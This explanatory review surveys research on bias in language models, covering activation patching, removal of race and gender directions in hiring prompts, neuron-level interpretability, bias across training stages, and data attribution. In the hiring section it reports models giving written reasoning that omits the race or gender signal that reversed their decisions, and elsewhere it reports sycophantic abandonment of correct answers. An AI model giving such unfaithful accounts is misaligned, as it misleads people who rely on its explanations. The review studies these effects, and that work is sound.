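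To see how the model interpreted the ambiguous words, Sun and colleagues used the smaller Llama 3 8B. They saved its activations at "black" and "white" and patched them into a different prompt, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour. Their race-blind score is the resulting change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race", averaged over layers. A positive score means the activations pushed the answer towards colour. In implicit prompts, the aligned model scored 0.188 for the ambiguous words, 0.189 for words explicitly described as colours and −0.345 for names. The base model scored −0.022 for the ambiguous words, so the words remained ambiguous in its activations. When the researchers had both models describe their own activations, the aligned model gave 74.4% fewer race-related descriptions than the base model.

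They then restored the concept of race by saving activations from the text "Race: black and white" and inserting them into the association prompts at the same two words. The bias in the aligned 8B model fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and the link between "black" and weapons fell from 90% to 57.5%. The insertion worked best in early layers. Fine-tuning the model to reinforce racial meanings also reduced the bias.

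Sun and colleagues suggest that post-training taught the model to suppress stereotypes when it represents race, and that an ambiguous prompt does not trigger this safeguard. The intervention is evidence that the missing concept of race matters, but it does not identify the safeguard. It also leaves a little under half of the bias, measured against the 50% that random pairing would give, so the missing concept is probably not the whole cause.

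A more innocent explanation is also possible: the aligned model may treat "black" as a colour. It may then pair the word with "revolver" because of the colour of guns, and with negative words because of expressions like "blacklist". This would explain why the colour prompts gave the same result as the ambiguous ones and why the bias disappeared with names. The score would then partly measure an association with a colour rather than with a group of people. The behaviour could still be harmful, because a reader might take the answer as a statement about race.

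On either reading, the output depends on a concept the model failed to represent, and a search for a "bias component" would probably miss that. Ablation can't remove an absent signal, and a sparse autoencoder would show the race feature as inactive, like nearly every other feature in its dictionary. Patching revealed the gap only because the researchers already suspected which concept was missing and had a prompt that contained it. The base model also helped by showing that the same words could have carried both meanings.

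### Hiring decisions and the reasons models give

In a hiring task, by contrast, the models did represent race and gender, and removing those representations reduced the bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in a name that signalled race or gender. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate. In simple prompts these instructions worked, and interview rates differed by less than two percentage points in the four open models they tested.

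Realistic details brought the bias back. When the prompt included Meta's name, location and a description of its culture, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black candidates grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

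When Karvonen and Marks removed all of Meta's language about diversity from the description, the bias in the three commercial models stayed about the same size. This rules out the simple explanation that the language caused the bias, but it does not show what did.

#### Written reasoning

A model's explanation of its decision can omit the cause, though asking for one seems easier than studying the model's activations. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning that accompanied biased decisions. The researchers also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had learned to reason at length in post-training, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the demographic signal reversed the decision, but the written reasoning never acknowledged the signal.

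Some of the 63 reversals may have had nothing to do with race or gender, because changing a name also changes the wording, and harmless rewording alone changed many answers in the medical test by Yang and colleagues. But random reversals should go in both directions about equally often, so they can't easily explain a consistent 10-point gap. In at least some of these cases, the reasoning left out a factor that influenced the decision.

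Karvonen and Marks call such reasoning unfaithful because it does not reflect what determined the answer. They suggest that the problem depends on the task. A model may need written steps to solve a hard problem, which makes those steps part of the computation. But it can judge a résumé without them, so the respectable justification it writes need not reflect how it decided.

#### Removing race and gender directions

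To reduce the bias from inside the four open models, the researchers used a much simpler tool than a sparse autoencoder. They collected activations from short, artificial scenarios about people of different races and genders. In each layer, they subtracted one group's average activation from the other's, divided each number by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction u for race and another for gender. They then changed every activation v as the model read a résumé:

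v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v · u measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the activations for one group average 4 along the race direction and those for the other average 2, b is 3, and the edit sets every activation's value along that direction to 3. Later layers then receive the same value along this direction for both groups, so it can no longer be used to distinguish them.

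The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. The method also worked on résumés that contained no names but mentioned an alumni network of a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a predominantly white one, such as Georgetown. This suggests that the direction represents something more general than particular names. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point in Gemma-2 and Mistral, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points in two Gemma-3 models. Setting the directions to zero instead of to the midpoint left Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers.

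This repair is impressive because directions taken from artificial scenarios also worked on real résumés. It shows that the models' decisions depended on information about race and gender, but not how the models turned that information into a preference. The researchers edited every layer and every token, so the result doesn't locate the step where that happens. They also took the directions from a kind of scenario in which the same models, when told not to discriminate, showed almost no bias, so race information alone isn't enough to produce the bias. Something about the company description or the demand for top candidates changes how the models use that information, through a mechanism that is still unknown.

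Knowing that a bias involves race is not enough to determine how to repair it. The models in the hiring task became fairer when they lost access to information about race, while Llama 3 became fairer in the word-association task when it gained access to that information.

### Whether single neurons are already readable

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret, a view that several groups challenged in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features and introduced a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons.

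*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata published in October by the interpretability company Goodfire, brought the argument to a wider public. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and models, and argues that neurons that seem to mix unrelated things have usually grown from one concept into neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

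Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

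*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, offers firmer evidence. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of the selected neuron activations in a newer Qwen model, and the model's error at predicting text rose by just 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

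These results may not mean that larger models are easier to understand. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Someone explaining one biased answer in the largest model would have far more neurons to follow.

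In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled in November, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The neuron's automated label, which describes when it is active, does not mention "John". A researcher who relied on such labels to explain a preference for "he" could overlook a neuron that adds "he" directly.

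If the optimists are right, explaining a bias would be easier in some respects. Neurons are the model's own parts, so a graph of them need not have the reconstruction errors that a sparse autoencoder introduces. Researchers wouldn't have to train a dictionary for every layer, or wonder whether another dictionary would give a different answer. But they would still have to test how the model uses each neuron, and a missing concept would be no easier to detect.

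Discarding weak activations could be a particular problem for research on bias. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when they are strongly active. But *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that the very highest activations account for only a small share of a neuron's causal effect, and that lower ones often come from quite different inputs. The two findings are compatible if most of the effect comes from activations that are strong but not extreme. Even so, a rise of only 2.9% in average error could conceal a large change in a bias, because few words in ordinary text depend on whether a doctor is "he" or "she". Anyone who discards weak activations would need to measure the bias itself before and after.

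Neurons also make it easier to compare versions of a model. Fine-tuning changes a neuron's weights but not its position, so researchers can match each neuron across versions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of their base versions, and the differences helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in the models.

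## Tracing a bias to a stage of training

Researchers can compare versions of a model to find out what fine-tuning changed. Applied to the whole of training, the same idea can show when the model learned a bias, even if nobody knows the mechanism. Someone with the right copies of a model can measure the preference for "he" after "doctor" in each one and see when it appears. There are four main designs:

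- Following checkpoints means measuring the bias at successive points in one model's training. If the preference for "he" is already there before fine-tuning starts, the fine-tuning data cannot have created it.
- Repeating the training with new random seeds shows how much of the bias is due to chance.
- Varying the data recipe means training several models in the same way on different mixtures of text.
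- Swapping fine-tuning data means taking two pre-trained models and two fine-tuning datasets and training all four combinations, to see whether the bias goes with the model or with the dataset.

Tracing a bias to a stage of training requires checkpoints and training data that most companies keep private, so the evidence comes largely from open model families such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia. The models in these experiments are small by current standards.

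### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Earlier work had found stronger cognitive biases in models fine-tuned to follow instructions than in their pre-trained versions, which made fine-tuning a possible cause. Itzhak and colleagues tested this by swapping the fine-tuning data of two models. OLMo-7B is normally fine-tuned on Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant, and T5-11B on Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks. The two models had developed opposite biases after their usual fine-tuning. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo's score went from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50.

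The researchers fine-tuned each model on each dataset with three random seeds, which gave twelve new models, and scored them on 32 biases. Each model then becomes a list of 32 numbers, or a point in a 32-dimensional space. If biases come from pre-training, models that share a pre-trained base should lie close together. If they come from fine-tuning, models that share a dataset should. The silhouette score measures this for each model:

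s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's average distance from the other models in its own group, and b is its average distance from the models in the other group. The average of s over all models is close to 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and close to 0 when they overlap.

Grouping the models by pre-trained base gave a clustering score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pre-training is the main source of these biases. Grouping by base also scored higher than grouping by fine-tuning data on their other measures of clustering. But 0.104 is a low score. Models with different bases were on average about 12% further apart than models with the same base, and for fine-tuning data the difference was about 4%. When the researchers used separate scores for thousands of individual scenarios,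 the results were closer, at 0.066 for base and 0.034 for fine-tuning data. Both were statistically significant, so fine-tuning data also affects the biases, though less than the base does.

The random seed considerably affected the scores for individual biases. Three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Three T5 models trained on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favouring their own group. The most common result among the three seeds (positive, negative or neutral) matched the original fine-tuned model's result for 63% of biases in OLMo and 60% in T5. Anyone who fine-tunes a model only once could therefore easily be wrong to blame the dataset for its biases.

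To save compute, the researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and used 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. This lighter fine-tuning may leave more of the pre-trained model intact, which would favour their conclusion. They also checked six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral, and found a similar pattern (0.096 against 0.014). This is reassuring but not decisive, because six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the split by base model would come out best by chance one time in ten.

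OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pre-training text, so "pre-training" here covers every difference between the two base models. Stereotyping is one of the 32 biases, but its average scores stayed between −0.06 and 0.02, so the study provides little evidence about bias against social groups.

The belief-bias results may be the most informative. Neither base model showed much of this bias, but after fine-tuning, all six OLMo models scored below zero and all six T5 models scored above zero, whichever dataset they were trained on. Something in the base models determined the direction of the bias, but only fine-tuning brought it out. Itzhak and colleagues call this a latent bias, and naming a single stage of training as its source would be misleading.

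### How early stereotypes appear

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, followed social stereotypes through more than 780 checkpoints. Their tests consist of sentence pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The bias score is the share of pairs for which

log P(stereotyped sentence) / its length > log P(other sentence) / its length

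A model with no overall preference would score 50%. Two standard collections, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, supplied 1,677 and 2,106 pairs. The method suits unfinished models because it doesn't require them to answer questions. When the researchers tried multiple-choice questions instead, early checkpoints kept choosing the same letters. This can produce a bias score near zero in a model that is biased on other tests.

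In OLMo 2 1B, the score rose most steeply during the first 130,000 steps, or 6.82% of pre-training, as the model was learning to predict language in general. It then stayed roughly level through the rest of training, including post-training, with small shifts for some types of bias. Although the steep rise came early in a run of about 4 trillion tokens, it spanned some 270 billion, almost as many as a Pythia model's entire training. A second run from the same starting weights, with more frequent checkpoints, shows that much of the change came sooner. Its CrowS-Pairs score was 46.1% before training, 54.0% after 5,000 steps and 57.7% after 20,000, about 1% of the way through a full run.

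Before training, the network had random weights and therefore no stereotypes, yet it preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57% of the gender pairs and 21% of the religion pairs. An untrained network gives nearly every token the same probability, so these preferences probably reflect how the two sentences divide into tokens. After 20,000 steps, the religion score had roughly doubled to 41%. The change during training is therefore more informative than the distance from 50%, which on its own would suggest a preference against stereotypes.

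#### Word counts in the training text

Yahia and colleagues suggest that the model picks up stereotypes in the same way as everything else, by learning which words occur together. To test this, they measured how strongly two words u and v are associated in the pre-training text, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) · P(v)) ]

P(u, v) is the frequency of v within 40 words of u. If "lazy" appears near "Italy" twice as often as chance would predict, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words is 1. If "diligent" appears near "Italy" half as often as chance would predict, the PMI is −1. The difference, 2, measures how much more strongly "Italy" is associated in the text with the stereotype "lazy" than with "diligent".

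The researchers correlated this difference with the model's preference across sentence pairs, adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent in the untrained networks but reliably positive from step 2,000 in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, and it persisted through post-training in OLMo 2. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues had found something similar for jobs in the first OLMo 7B (*How Far Can Bias Go?*, 2024). In a sample of its pre-training text, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The texts the base model generated followed these proportions closely but leaned even further towards men.

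These results make it likely that stereotypes follow the statistics of the text, but they are correlations, because neither team changed how often words occur together and then trained a new model. Passages that mention "Italy" near "lazy" may also share a source, a tone or a line of argument, and the model could be learning from any of these. Counting how often the words occur together also doesn't distinguish passages that assert the stereotype from those that reject it. Across checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score and a general language test had correlations of 0.89 to 0.96, but this timing is weaker evidence than it seems because any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will correlate.

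### Chance and the choice of text

Yahia and colleagues measured the effect of chance by comparing ten versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in their random seed. The final CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, a spread of 3.9 points. For stereotypes about physical appearance, they ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%, a spread of 19.4 points. The researchers conclude that an overall score can hide larger differences within particular types of bias.

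But only 72 of the pairs concern physical appearance, so 19.4 points is a difference of 14 pairs. If each model had settled each of these pairs by tossing a coin weighted 57 to 43, to match the average score, the standard deviation between models would have been 5.8 points. The actual figure was 5.9. For the whole collection, the same calculation gives 1.2 points, which also matches the actual figure. The small number of pairs is therefore enough to explain the much larger spread for appearance, without supposing that this bias is especially sensitive to chance.

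If the ten models had guessed at random on the 320 gender pairs, their scores would have had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, but it was only 1.3. Their gender preferences were more alike than independent guesses would be, which suggests a shared cause, such as the training text or the architecture.

The researchers also compared 25 models with 1 billion weights, each trained once on a different recipe. One series mixed two large collections of text, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline:

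| Share of DCLM-Baseline | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61.0% | 56.2% |
| 25% | 61.8% | 57.7% |
| 50% | 61.4% | 58.6% |
| 75% | 63.5% | 58.6% |
| 100% | 61.9% | 59.2% |

Yahia and colleagues emphasise that the StereoSet scores neither rise nor fall consistently as the share grows. This pattern may be noise, because each score has a margin of error of about two points, the intervals overlap, and a second run of the same recipe might have produced different scores. A real effect would be discouraging, because developers could not predict the bias of a mixture from the biases of its ingredients. On CrowS-Pairs, the scores rise consistently as the share grows.

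Other changes to the training data also had mixed effects. Leaving out text from Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by a quality filter, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

The clearest effect in the published scores came from a filter that selects educational pages. The CrowS-Pairs score was 59.2% for the whole of DCLM-Baseline, 55.4% for the top 10% of pages and 52.0% for the top 3%. The StereoSet score also fell, but by only two points. This is better evidence than a word count that the choice of text affects bias, because it comes from changing the text. But the pattern was picked out of 25 recipes after the scores were known, and the filter changes subject matter, style and sources all at once.

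### What post-training leaves in place

Post-training could replace one mechanism with another that has the same effect, leaving the score unchanged. To check for this, Yahia and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of three small models: OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They used causal tracing, adding noise to the subject, such as "Italy", and then restoring one activation at a time. For gender, race and profession, the results before and after post-training differed by no more than 0.17 at any layer, where 1 is full recovery.

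They then patched activations across models, restoring the base model with activations from the post-trained one and vice versa. If post-training had changed how the model represents "Italy", activations from the other model should work less well than the model's own. The two worked equally well, to within 0.024, at the subject's position in the first layer. The strength of the preferences changed only modestly, from a 14% increase for professions in OLMo 2 to a 9% decrease for professions in Llama 3.2.

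This is good evidence that post-training did not rebuild these stereotypes from scratch, but the test was not hard to pass. Post-training had barely changed the weights. Matching weight matrices had a median similarity of between 0.987 and 0.99992, where 1 means that two matrices point in exactly the same direction. The first layer is also close to the input, so restoring an activation there mostly removes the noise.

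Moreover, the noise removed only part of the preference. In the OLMo 2 base model, it reduced the gender preference from 0.241 to 0.145, so about 60% remained even with the subject obscured. Patching the subject cannot explain this remainder. The noise may have left some information about the subject intact, or the stereotyped word may have been more likely in that sentence regardless of the subject.

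The comparison also requires an assistant model and the base model it was trained from. The weights of the base model released as OLMo 2 1B had almost no similarity to those of its assistant version. By comparing weights, the researchers identified the different checkpoint that the assistant came from. Activations from an unrelated network would have been meaningless in this experiment, because the same position in each network's list of activations would represent something different.

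#### Stable layers and changing edges

These layers can be stable even though further training replaced many of the important edges in the bias circuits, because restoring the residual stream at a layer restores all the information there, whichever parts of the model delivered it. For example, one head in layer 10 might carry "male" from "doctor" to the end of the sentence before post-training, and a different head in the same layer might do so afterwards. The list of important edges would change, but patching whole layers would give the same result.

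*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* found that when models learned mathematical tasks, the edges in their circuits changed two to three times as much as the nodes, relative to their initial numbers. Nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks that edges connect. Part of this difference comes from how nodes are counted, because a node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does. The models also started out bad at these tasks, so they are only loosely comparable to a model that already has a bias. Still, the result means that seeing the same layers involved before and after training is weak evidence that the mechanism is unchanged.

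### Biases that appear only with fine-tuning

Other biases are nearly absent until fine-tuning. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) examines the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful but not if it is beneficial. In one scenario, a man releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies but not caring. The models rated how intentional the side effect was, from 0 to 10, in 40 harmful and 40 beneficial scenarios. The table gives the average rating for harm minus the average for benefit.

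| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

The gap among human participants in an earlier study was 3.15. In the larger Gemma-2-27B, fine-tuning raised it from 0.39 to 6.07.

Raimondi and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of the fine-tuned model with those of the base model, and this removed the bias almost entirely. They conclude that the bias is localised in a few middle-to-late layers. But the residual stream at layer 11 contains everything that the first 11 layers have computed, so the patched model is effectively the base model up to layer 11 and the fine-tuned model after it. The result shows that the later fine-tuned layers don't produce the bias on their own, but not that the bias sits in the patched layer.

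The last column also gives the best result over all layers, and some layer was almost certain to do well. This is because patching at the final layer makes the output depend almost entirely on the base model, which had little bias. The published results include only the gap, which would also be zero if the patched model gave every scenario the same rating.

Patching also undid other effects of fine-tuning. Average accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less, but Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 55.9% to 46.1%, close to the base model's 42.6%.

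The finding that the bias appears with fine-tuning is more secure, and a study of related biases found a similar pattern. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of getting a model to abandon a right answer, such as adding "I've grown to believe that C is the answer" to a question. The Llama base model switched to a wrong answer 11 times, compared with about 5,950 times for its post-trained version. In three other model families, the base model switched between 1% and 4% as often as the post-trained version.

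Base models might still represent such cues without acting on them. To check, Gupta and colleagues split the questions by whether the post-trained model had given in or held firm, then tested whether the base model's activations predicted which group a question was in. After controlling for question difficulty, they found only a faint signal, clearest for direct suggestions from the user. They conclude that post-training amplified this signal and changed its direction.

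This is compatible with the finding that stereotypes form early in pre-training, because both the kinds of bias and the tests for them differ. A link between "Italy" and "lazy" helps a model predict text, while deferring to a user or making consistent moral judgements matters more for an assistant. Comparing two sentences works on any language model, but a rating from 0 to 10 requires a model that answers the question. Llama's base model gave average ratings of 5.59 and 5.35, as we would expect even from a model that writes plausible numbers without judging the scenario. Raimondi and colleagues found little difference between harmful and beneficial scenarios in the base models' activations, but they looked only at the last token of the prompt, and in a base model the information may not be present there.

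The model may therefore learn the moral asymmetry in pre-training and learn to express it in fine-tuning, as with the latent belief bias in OLMo and T5. Raimondi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning amplifies existing asymmetries. Repeating their experiment with swapped fine-tuning data would be a good test of this.

### From a stage to a cause

Knowing the stage of training at which a bias arose may not reveal its cause. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked four successive versions of OLMo 3 7B for stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the workers' gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times after further training on preferences between answers, and 3.14 times after a final stage of reinforcement learning. If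 the base model had written about women half the time, the final model would do so 76% of the time. The differences between occupations persisted, with secretaries far more likely to be women than carpenters.

Most of this shift came with the example answers, but a researcher who had only counted words in that dataset would have expected a small change or even one in the opposite direction. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Some of the jump may come from the prompt, because the base model had to continue a first-person description while the later versions followed an instruction. Thaler and colleagues saw a similar shift in the first OLMo, where the final assistant overrepresented women relative to real employment figures, but their prompts changed in the same way.

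This shift is consistent with the stable scores that Yahia and colleagues found after post-training. Each StereoSet pair keeps the person the same and changes the description, so a model that became more likely to write about women in every occupation could get the same score as before.

The stages of training are not always separate. In the Qwen2.5 family, the base model followed misleading cues even more often than the post-trained one, about 5,580 times compared with 3,680. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers had used earlier assistant models to filter the pre-training data and to write some of it. They could not test whether this caused the difference. If it did, the base model learned an assistant's habits during pre-training, and attributing the bias to pre-training alone would miss the role of the earlier assistant models.

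Identifying the stage of training where a bias appears narrows the search for its cause. For OLMo 3's shift towards female characters, the search narrows from trillions of tokens of pre-training text to about 2.1 million example answers. But a developer who wanted to prevent the shift would still not know which examples to change, or whether the examples caused it at all.

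## Tracing a bias to particular data or rewards

The most direct way to find out whether a training example contributed to a bias is to remove the example, retrain the model and see whether the bias changes. Doing this for each of OLMo 3's example answers would take about 2.1 million training runs. Training-data attribution is an attempt to estimate the results without retraining.

### The influence of a single example

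Most attribution methods build on the influence function, a tool from statistics. The idea is to calculate what would happen if one example counted very slightly less in training, then scale the answer up to its complete removal:

change in f without example z ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

Here f is the output of interest, such as the logit difference between "he" and "she" after the doctor sentence, θ stands for the trained weights, and n is the number of training examples. The other terms are:

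- The test gradient, ∇f(θ), lists how much f would change if each weight rose a little.
- The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, comes from the Hessian H, which records how the average error on the training data curves as the weights change.
- The training gradient, ∇L(z, θ), lists how much the error on example z would change if each weight rose a little.

Training on z pushes the weights against the gradient of the error on z, so without z they would end up slightly further along that gradient. The inverse Hessian determines how much further. Removing z barely moves the weights in directions where the average error curves steeply, because the other examples hold them nearly in place, but it can move them a long way in directions where the average error is almost flat. The test gradient then converts this movement into a change in f.

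A toy model has a single weight, θ, which is its estimate of the share of doctors called "she". It learns from ten sentences, three of which have "she". If the error on a sentence is ½(θ − z)², with z = 1 for "she" and 0 for "he", the best θ is 0.3 and the curvature is 1. The estimated effect of leaving out one "she" sentence is (1/10) × 1 × 1 × (0.3 − 1) = −0.07. Retraining on the other nine gives θ = 2/9 ≈ 0.222, a change of about −0.078. With ten thousand sentences, the estimate and the true change would be almost identical.

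This is much harder to do for a language model. If the model has a billion weights, the Hessian has a billion times a billion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that avoid computing the full Hessian. The simplest, GradSim, ignores curvature and measures how similar the test and training gradients are. TrackStar and K-FAC estimate the curvature with much smaller matrices. All three also compress the gradients.

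The formula also assumes that training ended at a point of lowest error, with the error curving upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train language models that far, and the error is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The usual corrections make the calculation possible, but Sindlinger and colleagues note that they change what it estimates.

Even a perfect estimate of each training example's influence could miss the cause of a bias. If a thousand documents call doctors "he", leaving out any one of them will change almost nothing, although together they may account for the whole preference. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that this kind of redundancy lowers the performance of attribution methods. Ablation has the same problem when attention heads can compensate for one another.

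### Comparing the estimates with retraining

To check an attribution method, researchers remove random sets of training examples, retrain the model each time and compare the actual changes in its output with the changes the method predicted. The rank correlation between the two is called the linear datamodeling score. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) points out that computing this score takes hundreds of training runs, which rules it out for large models.

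*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports the best result so far. Its method fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, then calculates the gradient of an output backwards through every step of training. This gives the exact influence function without approximating a Hessian. To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B on instructions, then retrained it without random sets of 1% of the examples. The method's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the retraining results, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

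The drawback of MAGIC is that it needs a separate pass back through the whole training run for every output, and each pass takes about as much compute as the training itself (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*). Chen and colleagues developed versions that use less compute by combining several outputs in one pass, but the largest language model they tested had 92 million weights. Compute may be less of an obstacle for research on bias, because a bias score averaged over many prompts is one number and would need only one pass. That pass would still have to cover the stage at which the model learned the bias. If that stage was pre-training, the pass would be far longer than one through the fine-tuning run in Ilyas and Engstrom's test.

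Fixing the randomness also limits the answer to one model. Some biases varied widely between OLMo models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, so examples that mattered in one run may have mattered little in another. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging over several seeds to learn about the training procedure in general, which multiplies the computation again.

#### Whether the top-ranked examples are relevant

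Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more basic test of whether the examples that a method ranks highest are related to the behaviour at all. They trained one small model on text that included a particular property, such as a grammatical pattern, and another on the same text without it. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right, since those answers should depend on the removed text. Then they counted how many of the ten top-ranked training sentences had the property.

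For sentences like "There are few cars", the best method reached 86%. For facts, such as Paris being in France, no method did better than 35%. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", the best result was 30%, whereas an ordinary word search scored 100%. Of the patterns tested, reflexive pronouns are the closest to gender bias, because the model has to match a pronoun to the gender of a noun.

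The low figure is only partly a failure, because many of the other top-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". An attribution method applied to the doctor sentence might also return sentences without the word "doctor", and some of these could be real causes. A researcher who expects to see the stereotype spelled out would wrongly dismiss them.

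The experiment with facts shows how much a model can learn indirectly. The published percentages imply that one model gave correct answers for roughly 113 of the 601 facts that its training text supported well. After the researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, the retrained model was still correct on roughly 61 of the 113. Some sentences probably escaped the filter, but related facts can also lead a model to the right answer. For the same reason, deleting every sentence that pairs "doctor" with "he" might leave much of the preference in place.

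#### Removing examples and rewriting them

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence scores to change how often models decline questions that have no reliable answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples of four models with 1 to 7 billion weights, selected the top or bottom 2.5%, and retrained. Deleting the selected examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. When the researchers kept the questions but rewrote the answers to decline them, the models declined more often. When they rewrote the answers to be direct, the models declined less often. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had much less effect.

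The influence scores therefore identified good places in the training data to teach the behaviour, but deleting the original answers there did not reliably weaken or strengthen it. Hase and colleagues similarly found that the best layer to edit when changing a fact was not necessarily the layer that carried it. A developer could use influence scores to repair a bias without having found the examples that caused it.

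### Attribution applied to social bias

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, tested whether attribution can find the source of a gender bias they had created. They fine-tuned two models to predict occupations from 10,000 short biographies, to which they added 150 biased examples. They measured the bias as the share of male physicians the model identified as physicians, minus the same share for female physicians. They then ranked the training examples by how closely their gradients matched those of 50 biased answers, removed the top 100 and retrained. For comparison, they repeated the process with a ranking based on a general-purpose measure of text similarity.

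| Training data | Gap, Llama-3-8B | Gap, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the biased examples | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| With the biased examples | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| After removing the top 100 by attribution | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| After removing the top 100 by text similarity | 0.28 | 0.04 |

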